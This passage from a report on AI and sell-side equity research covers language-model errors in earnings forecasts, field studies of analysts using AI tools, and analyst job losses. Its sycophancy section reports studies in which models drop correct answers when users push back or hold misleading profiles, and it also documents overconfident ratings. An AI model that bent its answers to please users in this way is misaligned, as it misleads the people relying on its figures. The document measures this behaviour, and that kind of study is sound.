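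These rates aren't directly comparable because some count claims and others count whole answers. If each claim has an independent chance *h* of being invented, the chance that at least one of *n* claims is invented is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. At a rate of 5 percent, a forecast that rests on ten claims has about a 40 percent chance of including an invented one.

The usual remedy is to make the model cite the filing and then check the citation. FinGround splits an answer into claims and looks for the passage or table cell that supports each one. It recalculates derived figures, such as margins, using a library of 47 formulas. On one set of questions, unsupported claims fell from 18.6 percent with GPT-4o to 3.6 percent with FinGround. Better document search alone would have reduced them to 11.3 percent.

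Yet FinGround answered 75.1 percent of those questions correctly, while GPT-4o with the same document search answered 75.8 percent. Removing unsupported claims didn't make the final answers more accurate, perhaps because a model can cite genuine figures and still choose the wrong ones. The checker also caught only 71 percent of wrong figures that were within 5 percent of the truth. For EPS, even an error that small can be larger than the earnings surprise.

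### Units, periods and share counts

Many errors begin when the model misreads a real figure. Suppose Norbury Tools, the invented company from the earlier examples, earned $84 million in a quarter and had 100 million shares. Its filing states both figures in thousands.

| What the model uses | Profit | Shares | EPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct figures | $84 million | 100 million | $0.84 |
| Share count without "in thousands" | $84 million | 100,000 | $840 |
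| Last year's share count, before buybacks | $84 million | 105 million | $0.80 |
| Nine months' profit | $304 million | 100 million | $3.04 |

A range check would catch $840. The $0.80 is more dangerous because it looks normal, and a model that projects next year's EPS from it will start about 5 percent too low. Misreading both profit and shares as plain units would give the correct $0.84, since the two mistakes cancel.

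*FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) measured such errors by hiding numbers in the text of S&P 500 companies' annual reports and asking models to fill them in from the tables and surrounding text. In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4 got 95.6 percent right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91.9 percent and GPT-4.1 89.2 percent. Calculations with three or more inputs were harder. Of the 18 across both parts of the study, Gemini solved 15, Claude 11 and GPT-4.1 six, though 18 is too few for a firm ranking. Correcting only errors of scale would have raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 37.0 to 57.7 percent.

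Citations help less with misread figures than with invented facts. *Show Your Work* (2026) examined 944 confident but wrong answers from ten small open models. Of these, 57 percent had the wrong scale or unit and another 30 percent came from the wrong period or column. Software that looks for the quoted digits in the filing can't catch either kind of error, because the digits do appear there. The citation also has to include the column heading and the unit.

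Stronger models also confuse periods. In *FinRetrieval* (2026), Claude Opus with reasoning retrieved the right financial data 90.8 percent of the time, and 29 of its 46 errors involved the period, such as confusing a full year with its fourth quarter. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) describes a model that used the accounts of Amadeus Fire, a German staffing company, for the travel-technology company Amadeus IT Group. It also describes a model replacing missing earnings with zero. For a company that earns $0.50 a share each quarter, making that error for one quarter would reduce annual EPS from $2.00 to $1.50.

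Recalculating in code fixes arithmetic slips, the weakness Levy found in earlier models, but it can't fix a wrong formula. In one *FAITH* question, a fund bought 90 percent of a venture that purchased a shopping centre for $62.1 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took the cost of the fund's stake to be 90 percent of the price, or $55.9 million. The multiplication was correct, but a mortgage had covered most of the price, and the fund had invested only $20.2 million.

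A tester can expose this kind of error by changing the inputs. If she doubles the share count and leaves profit alone, EPS should halve. EPS should stay the same if she restates every figure in millions instead of thousands. Using a second language model to check for errors is less reliable. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested recent models on 973 financial documents containing 4,123 known errors, which the models had considerable difficulty detecting.

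### Sycophancy

A sycophantic model agrees with its user at the expense of accuracy. In the CFA Institute article *Now AI Can Pass Mock Exams. Can it Replace Investment Analysis?*, Kanokogi (2026) describes AI as sycophantic despite its good exam results, and warns that it may miss inconsistent assumptions and management claims that an experienced analyst would question.

Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Agreement*, measured the problem on questions about company filings. In one test, the user rejected the model's answer and proposed a wrong one. In another, the prompt included a description of the user's beliefs and past behaviour that favoured a wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column gives the results of the second test after another language model tried to filter out the biased information.

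| Model | No pressure | User proposes a wrong answer | Misleading user profile | Profile, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 87 | 49 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89 | 69 | 55 | 71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83 | 71 | 24 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79 | 66 | 32 | 65 |

GPT-5.2 kept its answers when a user openly contradicted it, but its score fell 38 points with the profile. Zhao and colleagues wrote each profile to conflict with the correct answer, so ordinary users' profiles would probably lower scores less. On a second set of tasks, which required the models to search for evidence with tools, the profile did not affect Claude Opus 4.5.

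An earnings forecast gives a model more room to agree with its user, because nobody knows the right answer yet. Suppose a fund manager tells her AI assistant that she owns a company's shares and expects its profit margin to recover. If the company has $1 billion in sales and 100 million shares, raising the assumed net margin by one percentage point to match her view adds ten cents to forecast earnings per share.

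Filtering recovered about 50 to 70 percent of the lost accuracy. To check a single forecast, a user can also run the same request twice, once with no profile and once with the profile of someone betting against the shares. If the EPS forecast changes while the evidence stays the same, the model is responding to the user.

### Overconfidence

Models' stated confidence is often uninformative. Boustanifar and Mansouri's models rated their confidence in every score, and about 30 percent of the ratings were exactly 0.80. Pairs of models also agreed less when both were confident, whereas they should agree more if confidence is a useful guide. Their average correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.48 when both were at or above their usual confidence, and to 0.33 under the strictest definition of confident. These correlations measure consistency rather than accuracy, because nobody knows a call's true "integrity"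 score. In the press-release test, which involved EPS itself, GPT-4 Turbo's confidence stayed high while its errors grew.

An overconfident model gives EPS ranges that are too narrow. Suppose a model gives ranges of plus or minus five cents and assigns each an 80 percent chance of containing the result. If only 60 of its last 100 ranges contained the result, and its errors follow a bell curve, the ranges should be about 50 percent wider, or plus or minus 7.6 cents. This correction requires past forecasts made without access to the results, preferably from several earnings seasons.

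A model that estimates a probability sensibly may still make a poor recommendation. In the experiment in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026), irrelevant pleasant images made models 16.8 percentage points more likely to choose a risky asset but barely changed their stated estimates of its chances.

### Judging analysts by the same standard

These benchmarks don't report how often working analysts would misread the same filings, so a model's 5 percent error rate can't be compared with a human one. People do make such mistakes. A spreadsheet error contributed to JPMorgan Chase's loss of about $6 billion in the 2012 "London Whale" trading affair. Experts also disagree about what a document supports. The three who labelled FinGround's test claims had an agreement score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

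Most of the faults that researchers have measured in analysts are faults of judgment, and several resemble those of the models. Analysts walk their forecasts down to levels that companies can beat, which looks a lot like sycophancy towards management, and their optimism about distant earnings resembles language models' optimism about share prices. A fair comparison should score the final EPS forecasts of both, after their normal checks and with every blunder included, because colleagues may already have checked an analyst's published forecast, while a model's raw output is unchecked.

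Rare blunders can make a model's average error larger than an analyst's, even if the model is usually more accurate. Suppose an analyst misses by five cents on average. A model misses by four cents in 98 percent of cases, but in the other 2 percent it misreads a unit and misses by a dollar. Its average error is 5.9 cents. If a check catches 90 percent of the blunders and the analyst makes those forecasts instead, the average falls to 4.2 cents.

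## Analysts who work with AI

Sell-side analysts mostly use AI for the reading and drafting that go with a forecast. *Artificial Intelligence in the equity research industry* (Christ, Kim and Yip, 2025) surveyed 190 of them at 140 firms. About 58 percent used AI at least "a little", but average use was 1.77 on a scale from 1 (none at all) to 5 (a great deal). The most common task was summarising text, and fewer than 3 percent used AI mainly to produce independent forecasts. When asked about benefits, 63 analysts named a lighter workload or lower costs, and 17 named more accurate estimates.

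Use has probably grown since then. Hebbia, which sells AI software to financial firms, surveyed 529 finance professionals and found that 93 percent were using or evaluating AI, but only 25 percent called it fully integrated (Knowles, 2026, *Survey finds AI core to Wall Street research workflows*). Field studies therefore mostly show what happens when AI changes an analyst's research but the analyst still chooses the EPS figure.

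### FactSet's AI launch

In December 2023 FactSet added a generative AI system called Mercury to its data service. An analyst can ask it in ordinary language which companies have rising debt, and it finds the data and draws a chart. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) treats the launch as a natural experiment, an event that gives some people a new tool for reasons outside the researchers' control. The paper covers 39,176 American research reports written by 413 analyst teams at 21 brokers from January 2022 to October 2024.

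The researchers had no record of which analysts used Mercury, so they counted a report as AI-assisted if it came out after the launch and named FactSet as a source. Some of the analysts who wrote those reports may have used FactSet only for ordinary data, and some in the comparison group may have used ChatGPT. Both errors tend to make a real effect look smaller. Software that detects AI-written text flagged more FactSet reports after the launch, but the difference was borderline significant.

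The comparison uses a method called difference-in-differences. With *F* as the average for reports that cite FactSet and *O* as the average for the others, the estimated effect is

(*F* after − *F* before) − (*O* after − *O* before).

The number of information sources in FactSet reports rose from about 19 to 24, while the number in other reports stayed roughly flat, so the effect is about five sources. The full calculation also adjusts for the analyst, the date, and the company and broker in each year.

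On this basis, the number of sources rose by 26 percent, topics by 24 percent and analytical methods by 21 percent. These figures are probably too high, because a report counts as a user's if it cites FactSet, and a report with more charts has more chances to do so. When Xue and colleagues classified analysts instead of individual reports, all three gains were about 14 or 15 percent. Comparing reports of similar length reduced the gains to between 9 and 12 percent, so much of the added content came from longer reports.

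The effects on speed, accuracy and trading volume are below. Speed is the share of reports that came out within three days of an earnings announcement. Accuracy is the difference between an analyst's error and the median error of analysts who forecast the same company's earnings in the previous 90 days, divided by the standard deviation of those analysts' errors. Trading volume is the extra trading around a report, as a percentage of the sample average. An asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

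| Version of the test | Speed (percentage points) | Relative accuracy | Extra trading volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | +3.3 | −0.157 | −21% |
| Comparison group reweighted to resemble users | +2.5* | −0.201 | −24% |
| Adjusted by month instead of year | −1.1* | −0.184 | −4%* |
| Analysts classified instead of reports | +3.2 | −0.100 | −3%* |

The gain in speed is small, and both it and the fall in trading disappear in some versions of the analysis. The loss of accuracy appears in all of them. If other analysts' errors have a standard deviation of 10 cents, a fall of 0.157 in accuracy means an extra error of about 1.6 cents.

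A November 2025 version of the study reported a far larger loss of accuracy, with forecast errors up by 59 percent, or 44 cents a share. The revised study includes a measure that is easier to compare with that figure, and it shows an increase of about 6 percent of the average error among analysts covering the same company. The smaller figure is the one to use. It is still a real loss of accuracy, but it is close to what a busy week might cause.

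The forecasts in this study became less accurate, but readers can easily miss this. *The upside of AI for investment analysis* (Klement, 2026) praises the richer and faster reports and concludes that AI improves investment analysis, without mentioning accuracy. One of Klement's readers objected that counts of sources and topics rise automatically when text becomes easy to produce, and asked whether the forecasts had improved.

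### Whether adopters were different beforehand

FactSet's users already differed from other analysts before Mercury existed. They had shorter careers, worked for smaller brokers, followed more companies and issued more forecasts. They were also somewhat more likely to have studied at a leading university. Broker size mattered most. Among analysts covering the same company, those at the smallest broker were 59 percentage points more likely to cite FactSet than those at the largest.

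Their reports already contained more sources and topics, but their forecasts were about as accurate as everyone else's. That is reassuring because a method that compares changes can handle groups that start at different levels, but it fails if the gap between them was already widening or if different people join after the launch.

The first possibility looks unlikely for content, because the two groups followed similar paths through most of 2022 and 2023. Accuracy could have begun to diverge earlier, though, since the quarter-by-quarter check covers only content. As for new users, FactSet's share of reports rose from about 25 percent to 50 percent, with the largest increases at smaller brokers and in larger teams. The other characteristics of its users changed little.

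Analysts' choice of when to use Mercury is harder to rule out as an explanation. An analyst may turn to it for a company she hasn't had time to study and would have forecast poorly anyway. JPMorgan and Wells Fargo also produced about 60 percent of the reports, so their habits could influence the results. The same test on reports citing Bloomberg and other data services showed no change in accuracy, which is some evidence against a general decline among analysts who use such services.

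### Too much to read

Xue and colleagues think that Mercury gave analysts more evidence than they could check and combine. Analysts who followed many companies had an accuracy loss of 0.174, while those who followed few showed no loss. The loss was also larger for small teams than for large ones, and on days when an analyst revised forecasts for several companies. These differences fit the explanation, but only the first is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and only in a one-sided test.

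The argument is weaker where it attributes the decline in forecast accuracy to conflicting signals. After the launch, FactSet reports contained more conflicting signals about whether earnings would rise, and reports with more conflict had less accurate forecasts. But conflict rose by only 0.016 on the study's scale, and each full point was associated with an accuracy loss of 0.256. The increase would therefore account for a loss of about 0.004, less than 3 percent of the decline.

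The researchers also gave a random forest the signals from each report, along with company accounts and recent analyst forecasts. Its accuracy did not fall for FactSet reports after the launch, which they take as evidence that the information was still good and people struggled to use it. They could be right, but a forest that relied mainly on the recent consensus would show no decline even if the reports had become uninformative. Positive and negative signals in the reports predicted later earnings as well as before, which is better evidence that the information was still good. The loss was also no larger in the fastest reports, as it should have been if analysts were skipping their checks.

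### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy banned ChatGPT for about a month from the end of March 2023. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same companies and could still use ChatGPT. A company's bad quarter affects both groups, so it can't easily explain a difference that emerges between them.

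The Italian analysts issued fewer forecasts during the ban, and forecasts became less accurate. They also relied more on information about the whole industry, presumably because information about individual companies takes longer to collect. Text detectors found less AI-like writing in their reports, evidence that many had obeyed the ban. The effects were stronger for analysts whose earlier reports looked AI-written and for those with a technical background, a difference that a general disruption such as a public holiday wouldn't explain.

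Investors seem to have noticed too. Share prices reacted more strongly to earnings announcements, as if less of the news had reached the market beforehand. The gap between traders' buying and selling prices also widened. An earlier draft, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that the gap widened most for companies with few analysts, institutional investors or foreign investors.

The effects of the month-long ban may overstate what ChatGPT had added to analysts' work, because analysts who had come to rely on it for summaries would need time to return to their old routines. They may also understate it, because analysts could switch to another service and ChatGPT was only four months old. A month is also too short to show whether analysts lose skills they stop practising, whether they learn to catch a model's errors, or whether their employers hire fewer juniors.

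The Italian and FactSet results point in opposite directions on accuracy. Xue and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT took over routine work and freed analysts' attention, while Mercury gave them more material to digest. This explanation is plausible, but the two studies also differ in country, period and how they identify users, and neither observed what analysts typed into the tools.

### Which analysts gain most

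Studies that compare brokers by their investment in AI are more favourable. *Beyond Automation*, by Shanthikumar and Yoo, found that analysts at investment banks with more AI investment published forecasts sooner after annual reports, especially once American companies had to tag their filings in a machine-readable format. These analysts also made better forecasts, took part in more earnings calls, and began to cover new companies and industries. The paper suggests that automation speeds up work on public documents, so analysts can spend more time on private information.

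Morgan Stanley has launched AskResearchGPT, an AI assistant that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to search and summarise the more than 70,000 research reports the bank publishes each year, according to CDO Magazine's *Morgan Stanley Rolls Out AskResearchGPT Powered by OpenAI* (2024).

Weaker and newer analysts seem to gain the most from AI. According to Christ and colleagues, an earlier version of Shanthikumar and Yoo's work found larger improvements among analysts who had been less accurate and less productive than their peers over the previous three years. Some of them would have improved anyway, because a bad three years is partly bad luck, so the relevant comparison is with equally weak analysts at banks that invested less in AI. Kimbrough, Subasi and Liu, in *AI-powered Analysts*, likewise found a larger gain in accuracy for analysts with less experience of the company. One junior analyst told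 Christ and colleagues that he used ChatGPT to catch up on a company's history, which older rivals knew from covering it for years.

Kimbrough and colleagues attribute part of the gain to less optimism and less decision fatigue, the decline in an analyst's accuracy as she makes more forecasts in a day. The finding on fatigue conflicts with the FactSet study, where AI appeared to hurt most on busy days. The kind of AI may explain the difference. A broker that builds its own system can fit it to its analysts' work and train them to use it, whereas only 17 percent of the analysts in Christ and colleagues' survey had received any AI training from their firm in the previous two years. But brokers that invest heavily in AI may also pay analysts better and buy more data, and both could make forecasts more accurate even without AI. This problem is less serious in the Italian study, because the government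 decided who lost access.

### Whether forecasts grow more alike

So far, the evidence on forecasts links AI with less herding among analysts. Shanthikumar and Yoo found that greater AI investment went with bolder forecasts, particularly where private information mattered and analysts could get it. The Italian analysts' shift towards industry-wide information when they lost access to ChatGPT also suggests that the tool had helped them say something specific about each company. Analysts' errors might still become more correlated, as they do when analysts herd, if half of all analysts ask the same system the same question.

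Grennan and Michaely (2021) found that competition from outside AI technologies made analysts' written research less novel. Analysts covering companies with abundant data shifted towards work that relies on soft skills, such as arranging meetings between investors and executives.

These findings are compatible because a bank with its own archive and assistant gives its analysts something rivals lack, while a data service sells the same assistant to all its customers. A better test of the second case would measure whether the errors of analysts who cite FactSet became more correlated after December 2023. Xue and colleagues measured how far each analyst's error differed from the median, which can't show whether the errors became more correlated.

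### Copying and overruling the model

Analysts appear more willing to publish a model's text than to use its forecasts. The fall in AI-like text during the Italian ban implies that some had been publishing sentences written by ChatGPT. Christ and colleagues interviewed more than a dozen analysts, and only one discussed using current AI tools to forecast earnings. The rest thought AI wasn't ready for it. The most common obstacle in the survey was concern about accuracy or bias, which 55 percent named. Several analysts had caught tools summarising information incorrectly.

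No published field study seems to have recorded what analysts do when a model's EPS forecast disagrees with their own. It would need three numbers for each company, namely the analyst's first forecast, the model's forecast and the analyst's final one. The weight the analyst gives to the model is then

*w* = (final − first) / (model − first).

If an analyst starts at $2.00, sees a model forecast of $2.10 and publishes $2.03, she has moved 30% of the way to the model's forecast, so *w* is 0.3. A value of 0 means she ignored the model, and 1 means she copied it. A good user of AI would have a higher *w* when the model's forecast turned out to be closer to actual earnings than her initial one.

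An analyst who chooses between her own forecast and a model's has to choose well to benefit from the model. Suppose her forecast is closer for three companies in four, and the closer forecast always misses by 5 cents and the other by 9. Her average error is 6 cents if she always keeps her own forecast and 8 cents if she always uses the model's. To do better than 6 cents, she has to pick the closer forecast more than 75 percent of the time. If she picks it only two times out of three, her average error is about 6.3 cents, so she would do better without the model.

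These proportions resemble the results of a press-release test in *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI* (Li, Tu and Zhou, 2024), where GPT-4 Turbo was closer than the analysts in more than a quarter of cases. Li and colleagues suggest that the hard part of an analyst's job may shift from processing information to judging a model's output. An analyst needs less judgment if she averages her forecast with the model's, and Cao and colleagues found that combining people and machines substantially reduced extreme errors in share-price forecasts.

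### Forecast errors since 2022

If AI were making analysts much more accurate, their consensus forecasts might have improved since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. *Has Earnings Forecast Accuracy Improved in the AI Era?*, a preprint from July 2026, examines 81,636 quarterly announcements by companies in the S&P 500 and the Russell 2000, an index of smaller American companies. For the S&P 500, the average forecast error was 0.25 percent of the share price in 2015–2019, 0.32 percent in 2020–2022 and 0.22 percent in 2023–2025.

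Most of the fall after 2022 reverses the rise during the pandemic, when lockdowns and broken supply chains temporarily made earnings hard to predict. Comparing the last period with 2015–2019 excludes the pandemic and shows an improvement of only 0.03 points.

Rising share prices could account for the fall from 0.25 to 0.22, because the measure divides each error by the share price. It would fall that much if prices rose 14 percent faster than earnings and errors stayed the same relative to earnings. The average share price in the S&P 500 sample nearly doubled, from about $110 to $209. Multiplying the average errors by these prices gives errors of roughly 27 cents in the first period and 46 cents in the last. Companies also earned more per share by then, so analysts hadn't necessarily become worse, but the preprint gives little reason to think they had become better.

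For the Russell 2000, the average error fell from 4.02 percent before the pandemic to 1.90 percent after it, while the median rose from 0.27 to 0.42 percent. The typical forecast got worse, but the average fell because a few enormous misses had inflated the earlier figure. The preprint also has a chart in which the median falls, and attributes the difference to its treatment of outliers. But capping the most extreme 1 percent of errors doesn't change the median, so one of the two results must be wrong.

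The sample also includes only companies that were in the indexes at the end of 2025, so it omits those that failed or left earlier. It doesn't identify which analysts used AI. Christ and colleagues found such low average use that a large effect on the whole consensus by 2025 would have been surprising. The preprint acknowledges that it can't separate any effect of AI from the effects of the economic recovery or better data and disclosure.

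### Saving time and needing fewer analysts

AI's benefits to analysts are clearer in how much they produce than in how accurate their forecasts are. Analysts who use AI write fuller reports and probably issue more forecasts. Their forecasts seem to become more accurate at brokers that invest heavily in AI, but became slightly less accurate among users of one widely sold tool.

Even if AI reliably saved time, the number of analysts a bank needs would depend on how it used that time. Christ and colleagues cite estimates from Citibank that analysts spend 30 to 40 percent of their time collecting and analysing company and industry research, and that AI could save up to 25 percent of that, or at most 10 percent of the working week. The average team in the FactSet study follows 22 companies, so it could use the time to follow two more, or a bank with ten such teams could cover the same companies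 with nine. Shanthikumar and Yoo saw coverage expand at banks that invested in AI, but a bank under pressure to cut costs could employ fewer analysts instead.

The field studies are also poorly suited to detecting replacement, because they observe analysts who are still publishing. Xue and colleagues kept only teams that issued reports both before and after Mercury's launch. If a bank had closed a team in January 2024 and given the companies it covered to a colleague with an AI assistant, the closed team would not be in the data.

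## The economics of replacing analysts, and the record on jobs

Headcounts, announced cuts and career records are better evidence of whether analysts are being replaced than studies of analysts who are still publishing. They show that analyst jobs began to decline more than twenty years ago, long before ChatGPT, and that much of the decline comes from changes in how investors pay for research.

### What clients pay for

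Investors rarely buy an earnings forecast on its own. Traditionally, a fund that liked a broker's research sent its trades through that broker, and the commission paid for both the trading and the research. Grennan and Michaely (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and High-Skilled Work*, note that banks therefore generally treat research as a cost center.

The magazine *Institutional Investor* asks funds every year what they value in an analyst. According to Grennan and Michaely, industry knowledge, integrity, responsiveness and access to company managers rank near the top, while earnings estimates and stock picks come last. One likely reason is that data companies collect the forecasts, so a client can see the consensus without paying any particular analyst.

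Funds spend most of their research budgets on direct access to analysts and company executives, according to Euromoney's *Is the brain drain over?* JPMorgan leads that part of the market, although it is known for charging very little for written research. What a client pays a broker has traditionally depended heavily on how many meetings the broker's analysts hold with the client.

Analysts also brief the bank's own salespeople and help its other businesses. In *Investment Research*, Ghose (2026), a former analyst, describes research as increasingly a marketing tool for investment banking, derivatives trading, wealth management and prime brokerage (lending and other services for hedge funds). He gives the example of Goldman Sachs, whose analysts forecast in November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, that the company would have more than $600 billion in revenue by 2030.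 A month earlier, the trading firm Citadel Securities had bought a minority stake in Wolfe Research to help it win new business.

Forecasting EPS is only a small part of an analyst's work. A model that outperforms analysts at it could still threaten their jobs if clients stopped paying for the rest.

### How MiFID II changed the bill

Suppose a fund pays brokers €750,000 a year in commissions, of which €250,000 is for carrying out trades and €500,000 is for research. The money comes out of the fund's assets, so the investors pay it, and the fund's manager has little reason to ask whether the research is worth the price.

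MiFID II ended this arrangement in Europe in 2018. If the manager in this example made a profit of €3 million before the change and now pays the €500,000 itself, its profit falls by a sixth. It will probably drop the brokers whose analysts it rarely calls.

McGraw Hill's *Career Outlook for Equity Analysts* (2025) gives European payment rules as a reason banks cut analysts, and says the heaviest cuts came in Europe and Asia. The rules explain the Asian cuts less well, though some global funds may have applied them everywhere. Investors have also moved money into index funds, which hold every share in an index and don't need opinions on individual companies. Any change in the number of analysts from before 2018 to after 2022 therefore reflects at least two large causes unrelated to language models.

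### From a cheaper forecast to fewer jobs

Economists usually study a technology's effect on employment by dividing jobs into tasks. An analyst's tasks include updating a spreadsheet, forecasting earnings per share, questioning executives and explaining a view to clients. If a machine can do the first two more cheaply than an analyst, the bank has a reason to automate them.

Most of the cost of a forecasting system comes from building it, and running it for one more company costs little. Once several banks and data companies have such systems, competition should push the price of a forecast down towards the cost of running the model and checking its output.

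Lower costs can increase demand for analyst coverage. In 2023 the German bank Berenberg stopped covering around 100 medium-sized American companies and cut 20 jobs in New York. Its managing partner wrote that the potential revenue did not justify the cost of expanding the coverage, according to eFinancialCareers (2023). At a lower cost, the bank might have kept covering some of those companies. But many companies probably lack analysts because few investors want to trade their shares, and cheaper forecasts won't make more investors want to.

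The remaining tasks may also become more valuable. Grennan and Michaely use the level of social-media data on a company as a proxy for AI. When that level went from low to high, analysts attended about 2.7 more meetings a quarter with the company's managers or with investors. On earnings calls, they asked fewer questions about sales and profits and more about things that are harder to measure, such as brand strength.

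The economist Timothy Bresnahan objects to this whole approach. He argued in 2019 that businesses use AI as they use other software, as part of a larger system, and that it rarely takes over a worker's task. They avoid it where mistakes are expensive, and most work doesn't divide neatly into separate pieces. Models can now carry out much longer pieces of work than they could then. His argument is still relevant to an analyst's client calls, but less relevant to forecasting next quarter's EPS, which is among the most self-contained and repetitive tasks in professional work.

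Grennan and Michaely expected AI to push analysts away from the largest companies, where data is plentiful and results are usually close to guidance, and towards smaller ones, where an analyst has to talk to customers and suppliers. This seems to conflict with the back-tests, in which machine forecasts did better relative to analysts' on small companies. But analysts can lose their jobs even where their forecasts are accurate, because investors would hardly notice the loss of one of the several dozen who follow Apple, while a small company may have only one.

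### One analyst and fifteen companies

A hypothetical example shows how much a bank might save. All its figures, including analysts' pay and the price of the model, are assumptions.

An analyst covers 15 companies, works 2,500 hours a year and costs the bank $400,000, including bonus and benefits, or $160 an hour. She spends 750 of those hours building and updating forecasts, and the other 1,750 on clients, executives and writing. A model could redo each company's forecast 50 times a year, or 750 runs in total, at $2 each. A person would check each run in 20 minutes.

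| Arrangement | Human hours | Yearly cost | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst does everything | 2,500 | $400,000 | |
| Model forecasts, analyst checks it and does the rest | 2,000 | $321,500 | −20% |
| The same, at $20 a run | 2,000 | $335,000 | −16% |
| The same, at $2 a run but with one-hour checks | 2,500 | $401,500 | +0.4% |
| Model forecasts with 20-minute checks, nobody does the rest | 250 | $41,500 | −90% |

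How much the bank saves depends mainly on whether clients still want the other 1,750 hours of work. If they do, it saves about a fifth of the analyst's cost, but if they want only forecasts, it saves nine-tenths and needs hardly any analysts.

Checking time comes next. With *H* hours now spent on forecasts, *n* model runs, a price of *p* per run and an hourly cost of *w*, the bank saves money only if each check takes less than

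*H*/*n* − *p*/*w* hours.

That is about 59 minutes at $2 a run and 52 minutes at $20. The model's reliability matters much more than its price, because paying ten times as much per run adds only the cost of seven minutes of checking. The example leaves out the cost of mistakes that the checks miss, which could easily exceed the bill for the model.

Saving a fifth of the hours would let four analysts cover the 75 companies that five cover now. Cheaper analysis would therefore preserve all five jobs only if demand for coverage grew by 25 percent, to about 94 companies. A small bank may also find it hard to turn the saved hours into lower salary costs. If it has one specialist in drug companies and another in banks, the hours saved add up to only two-fifths of one job, which is too little to cut a position, and neither specialist can easily take over the other's clients.

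### Analysts with the most data to compete with

Grennan and Michaely tested the task argument on American analysts from 2010 to 2016. They used the number of social-media posts about a company as a proxy for competition from AI. TipRanks, which sells AI-generated stock ratings, uses such posts in its scores, so more posts should mean stronger competition. The average analyst covered 8.5 companies, two of which were in the top quarter by number of posts.

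Analysts don't choose their companies at random, so a simple comparison could mislead. For example, those who cover famous technology companies might leave for better offers. The researchers therefore used the length of headlines in *USA Today*, which can affect how many posts a company gets for reasons unrelated to its business. Editors shorten a headline when advertisements leave less room for it, and shorter headlines attract more posts. A check of more than 7 million newspaper headlines found no meaningful link between their length and a company's size, profitability or recent share returns.

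On average, 3.9 percent of analysts left the profession each quarter. Covering about 2.4 more high-data companies raised that rate by 0.6 percentage points, which over a year means about 17 departures for every 100 analysts instead of 15. Among the most accurate analysts, the departure rate rose by about 60 percent, although the paper gives two different starting rates for them, 0.7 and 0.073 percent a quarter. *Institutional Investor*'s "all-stars" left no more often than before, perhaps because the award depends more on relationships with clients than on accuracy.

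When a company entered the top quarter for posts, analysts who stayed were also about 10 percent more likely to stop covering it and 7 percent less likely to start.

Not every analyst who left the profession was replaced by a machine. Grennan and Michaely looked up about 25 leavers a year on LinkedIn and found that about 35 percent had gone into asset management or buy-side research, where they could use the same skills. The analysts most exposed to AI were more likely than others to take jobs outside research, such as investor relations. The data on departures doesn't distinguish resignations from dismissals.

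The study's main weakness is its measure of AI. A heavily discussed company has more public information and more amateur commentators even if no machine reads the posts, and either could reduce an analyst's value. An alternative measure, the number of times bots downloaded company filings, gave similar results, which lends the finding some support. However, the link with departures was reversed where an analyst's own employer had bought AI or data companies. Outside technology may therefore push analysts out, while technology inside the bank helps to keep them. Michaely also had a financial interest in TipRanks, which supplied the data, and sat on its board.

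The study is still the best evidence that machines displaced some analysts, and its data ends before MiFID II and ChatGPT. But the systems of 2016 could not read a filing and discuss it with a client, so the study's results are a poor guide to how many jobs today's models might replace.

### Headcounts since 2000

Several organisations have counted analysts, each covering a different group. The earliest estimate, reported in Euromoney's *Equity analysis*, is from the research firm Tabb. IR Impact's *Fall in number of investment bank research analysts* gives a broader count that includes economists and bond strategists. The third count comes from Coalition Greenwich's *Wall Street analyst teams are still shrinking*, and the last from Vali Analytics, quoted by Bloomberg (2025). The final column is calculated from the other two.

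| Group | Start | End | Average change a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell-side analysts, US and UK | 16,200 (2000) | 9,300 (about 2006) | −9% |
| All research analysts, 12 largest investment banks | 6,634 (2012) | 5,981 (2016) | −3% |
| Analysts, 12 largest investment banks | 4,400 (2012) | 3,100 (2020) | −4% |
| Equity analysts, 15 largest banks | almost 4,600 (about 2015) | about 3,000 (January 2025) | −4% |

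The earliest decline in analyst jobs was also the fastest. After the technology bubble burst, accusations of biased research led to tighter limits on using analysts to win investment-banking business, and research became less profitable. Tabb expected only 6,000 analysts to remain by 2008.

Cuts seem to have sped up again after MiFID II. InvestmentNews' *Decline of brokerage research accelerates as disruptive forces reshape industry* (2019) reported that the number of analysts at 12 major banks had fallen by 8 percent to 3,500, which implies about 3,800 beforehand. If this is the same series as Coalition Greenwich's, the banks lost about 600 analysts in the six or so years before that drop and another 700 by 2020. The article, published three years before ChatGPT, mentioned machines doing more of the work, along with the growth of index funds.

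These counts can't isolate the effect of language models. The Vali figures cover ten years, only the last two after ChatGPT's release. If the number of analysts kept falling at the same rate, about 2,750 would remain by January 2027 without any additional effect from AI. A much lower figure would suggest that something had changed, but the cause could be a bad year for bank profits rather than AI.

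More recent figures from China present a similar problem, because regulators there reduced the fees that mutual funds pay, including the trading commissions that support research. Commissions from institutional clients fell 36 percent, from 24.9 billion yuan in 2023 to 15.9 billion in 2025, according to Huxiu's *卖方研究，进入"半价时代"* ("Sell-side research enters the half-price era", 2026). Brokers' research departments had 9,721 staff at the end of 2023, 9,619 a year later and 7,591 at the end of 2025.

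The last two figures imply a fall of 21 percent in 2025, but Huxiu's article puts it at 3.68 percent. Perhaps the brokers' association changed whom it counts as research staff, in which case the smaller figure is the better guide. More than 70 percent of brokers were using AI in their research by then, yet the number of reports also fell in 2025, according to Eastmoney's *结构优化 AI赋能 券商研究业务加速转型* (2026). If AI had mainly replaced staff, the remaining analysts could probably have kept up output. The fall in both staff and reports looks more like the result of lost income.

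### Berenberg and other announced cuts

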